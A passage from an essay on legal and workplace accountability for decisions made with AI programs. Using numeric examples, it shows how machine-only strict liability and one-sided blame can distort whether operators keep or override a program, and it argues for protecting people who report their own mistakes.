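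Strict liability can backfire if it applies only to machines. In the earlier example of a hundred imagined shortages, operators' choices led to twelve deaths and a program's to eight. If the company always has to pay when the program chose, but families win only a quarter of cases when a person chose, the company would pay for eight deaths with the program and three with the operators. It would save money by keeping the operators, and four more people would die. A rule that makes the company pay for wrongly disconnecting a patient, whoever or whatever made the choice, avoids this.

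Personal blame also discourages useful overrides. In the seal example, a missing seal costs the firm €10,000 and a needless one €150, so the planner should add a seal whenever she thinks there is more than about a 1.5% chance that the site needs it. Suppose her manager blames her three times as much for wrongly overriding the program as for accepting its mistake. If she wants to minimise blame, she will override only when she is more than 75% sure that the site needs the seal. When her estimate falls between 1.5% and 75%, her decision to leave the seal out loses the firm money on average, but the firm's records show only that she followed the program.

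Making the company liable to outsiders doesn't remove this pressure, because the company can still punish the planner internally. It also has to assure her, as the EDPS recommends, that it won't punish justified overrides, and keep that promise when one turns out badly. Managers should also judge her acceptances of the AI's recommendations by whether they were justified, or she will learn that agreeing is always safe.

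The case for protecting people from punishment is strongest when the company depends on them to report mistakes. An operator who nearly disconnected the wrong district may be the only person who knows, and she has little reason to report it if doing so could get her fired. US aviation regulators generally waive penalties for people who report their own unintentional violations within ten days to a system run by NASA, though not for crimes or accidents. Companies have a similar motive to keep quiet, because a log of near misses can become evidence against them. Courts can reduce the benefit of hiding a log by ordering its disclosure, but a company can still choose not to keep one.

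Some individual accountability has to remain, because a person who knows the company will always pay may take less care. A company can require everyone to explain their decisions but punish only those who conceal a mistake or act recklessly, such as by approving a list without looking at it when they had time to read it.
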